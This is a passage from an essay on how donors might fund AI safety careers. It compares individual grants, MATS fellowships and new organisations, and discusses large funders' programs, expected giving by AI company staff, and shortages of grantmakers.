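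However, the hiring managers said organisations couldn't take on more junior people mainly because too few senior researchers were available to supervise them. A grant to a new group doesn't increase the number of senior researchers, and the field may lose a mentor if an experienced person leaves an existing team to run the group.

Experienced readers of Kidd's post also doubted that encouraging more founders would help. One reader usually advises people to work in the field first, because founders must constantly decide what is worth doing, with no mentor to defer to and often no clear feedback when they are wrong. Ordinary start-ups get that feedback from their customers. Another reader thought new organisations were most valuable when they worked on neglected problems, and worried that incubators and pitches would produce more companies like the existing ones.

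Recruiting people through new programs and organisations can also backfire. A commenter who helped with recruitment workshops between 2018 and 2020 recalled that their clearest success in changing someone's mind was a participant who then quit their job and went to OpenAI to work on making AI more capable. The commenter still guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm.

The strongest reply to these doubts is that founders often start as funded individuals. Jesse Hoogland went through MATS before he co-founded Timaeus. Robert Long founded Eleos AI a year after his $7,200 regrant for research on AI consciousness. Manifund reports that Eleos has since raised more than $2 million and tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 for signs relevant to its welfare. Both cases suggest that a funder can help create organisations without waiting for somebody to propose one, though organisations may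 still be as scarce as EA Funds believes.

A first grant to a group can also be much smaller than $167,000. EA Funds says that a $25,000 grant often determines whether a pilot happens. At that size, $500,000 would fund 20 pilots, and the funder would learn something about each founder before committing more.

### Comparing the evidence on equal terms

| | Individual grants | MATS | New organisations |
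|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Sempere's review of 23 early grants, some of them for events or other causes | Alumni surveys and publication records | Success stories such as Timaeus and Eleos |
| Selection | A light review by fund managers | A third of applicants in 2022, about 1 in 18 in 2026 | Funders' contacts, then chosen again because they succeeded |
| Follow-up | About two years | From under a year to over two years in the 2024 survey | Up to about three years |
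| Missing outcomes | 6 of 23 grants | 54% of alumni in the 2024 survey | No list of failures |
| What counts as success | Meeting the fund's apparent hopes | Working on AI safety, with or without an employer | Surviving, growing and raising money |

Sempere's 48% and MATS's 75% measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show which is the better use of money. Someone can work in AI safety for years without producing anything useful, or do excellent work on a grant and then leave the field. MATS also counts independent researchers as successes, so many of its successes may be people whom a small-grant fund is paying.

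Even with a shared definition of success, the answer would depend on numbers nobody has measured. Suppose a MATS place costs $60,000 and 75% of fellows are still in the field two years later, while a stipend costs $40,000 and 45% of recipients are. If 60% of the fellows and 30% of the stipend recipients would have been in the field anyway, each additional person costs $400,000 through MATS and $267,000 through stipends. If only 45% of the fellows would have been in the field anyway, the MATS figure falls to $200,000, making it the better choice.

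A donor can't make this calculation for new organisations, because nobody has counted how many closed after receiving a first small grant. The evidence isn't sufficient to rank the three options, but it does show that applicants with relevant earlier work tend to do better and that newcomers value mentors highly. A funder can use both findings whichever option it prefers.

### What large funders now pay for

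Large funders increasingly pay individuals directly. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* covers graduate study, unpaid internships, independent study and career exploration for people in any country. Applicants submit a proposal and a personal statement of at most 250 words each, plus a short budget and a CV. The foundation aims to answer within six weeks, and in May 2026 it began evaluating applications jointly with BlueDot.

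The page profiles several past recipients. Alexandra Souly, a software engineer, used her grant to leave Microsoft and take a master's degree, and now tests models at the British government's AI Security Institute. Bryce Cai planned to study technical safety but took an internship in biosecurity, which led to a job. He estimates that his move into AI safety would otherwise have taken several months longer. These are selected successes, like Manifund's, and the page gives no success rate.

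This kind of program covers much of what the Long-Term Future Fund used to pay for, such as six months of retraining for a software engineer. It suits people on their way to a career better than those who want to keep working alone for years. Coefficient Giving also wants to fund people who can't find enough money elsewhere, and may reject a promising applicant who has equivalent support. A small funder that pays such a person first may save Coefficient Giving money without changing the outcome.

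Another of the foundation's calls covers projects that help the field grow. Grants can be small and can go to individuals, but they average about $300,000, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Capacity building to address risks from transformative AI*. Together with the MATS and Anthropic fellowships, these programs reduce the need for small funders to pay for ordinary career changes.

Mentored programs have also created some new demand for grants. MATS found that most obstacles to a career in alignment shrank for fellows in its winter 2023–24 program, but funding became a bigger one. Nearly half of the 106 respondents to the 2025 survey had received further funding after the program. MATS now offers extensions of 6 to 12 months at $7,680 a month, and more than 80% of fellows who apply get one. Small grants remain useful for fellows who don't get an extension, for researchers whose topic has no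 willing mentor, and for people who need a funding decision within days.

### The money expected from AI company staff

Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026 valued the company at $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price. Many employees may also become large donors, but most of their shares are locked up until spring 2027.

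Much of this money may arrive late, go to other causes or never come. The pledges are voluntary and revocable, and their value depends on the share price (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). Donors may prefer global health or animal welfare to AI safety. EA Funds cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of Stripe that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year in intended giving. She assumes the wealthy will give away about 10% of their wealth a year, but Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* notes that they gave only about 1% to 1.5% in earlier booms. At that rate, her lower figure would be roughly $4 billion to $6 billion a year across all causes.

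Even a small share of that would far exceed everything the Long-Term Future Fund gave away. If the money comes, a good small project will seldom fail simply because the field has run out of funds, but it may still fail because no funder has heard of it or had time to review it.

### What limits good grantmaking

Staff at Coefficient Giving think the main shortage is of grantmakers. The foundation expected to make about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026 with its main funding partner, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026). It has shifted towards looking for important gaps and finding people to fill them, which takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications, and it had to close an open call to free up that time. The staff acknowledge that good founders are scarce too, but say grantmakers with more time can find more of them, including people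 outside their own networks. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity, likewise warns in its guide *Grantmaking for AI safety* that much of the new money could take years to spend. The charity discloses in the guide that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

Scott Alexander asked why charities didn't just hire the many bright young people who wanted grantmaking jobs. Someone who had argued for more grantmakers replied that the foundation does hire recent graduates, and some contribute quickly, but that senior people who can manage them are much scarcer. Manifund avoids the hiring problem by giving budgets to people who already have other jobs.

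Caleb Parikh disagreed when he closed the Long-Term Future Fund. He argued that the field lacked people who notice underrated ideas more than it lacked evaluators' time. If he is right, a foundation that doubles its staff will mostly find more projects of the kind it already favors.

The two views apply to different decisions. The hours spent on review clearly matter for a pile of applications like Nora's. A funder that accepts one applicant in five and spends four hours on each application would need about 240 hours to award a dozen stipends, or $24,000 at $100 an hour. Even with more time, it would not learn from those applications which research direction the field is neglecting. Coefficient Giving's search for new founders needs both time and knowledge of the field, since somebody must first see the gap and then spend weeks looking for a person to fill it.

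A donor with $500,000 and no staff could avoid most of the work of selecting researchers by giving to MATS, which has already ranked its applicants. But several large funders support MATS, so another $500,000 may change little. A donor with access to a good evaluator could do more by funding people and groups that the large programs overlook. That donor could reasonably split $200,000 among five researchers who each have some earlier work and an adviser, split $100,000 among four pilot projects, and hold back $200,000 for whichever of the nine turn out well.
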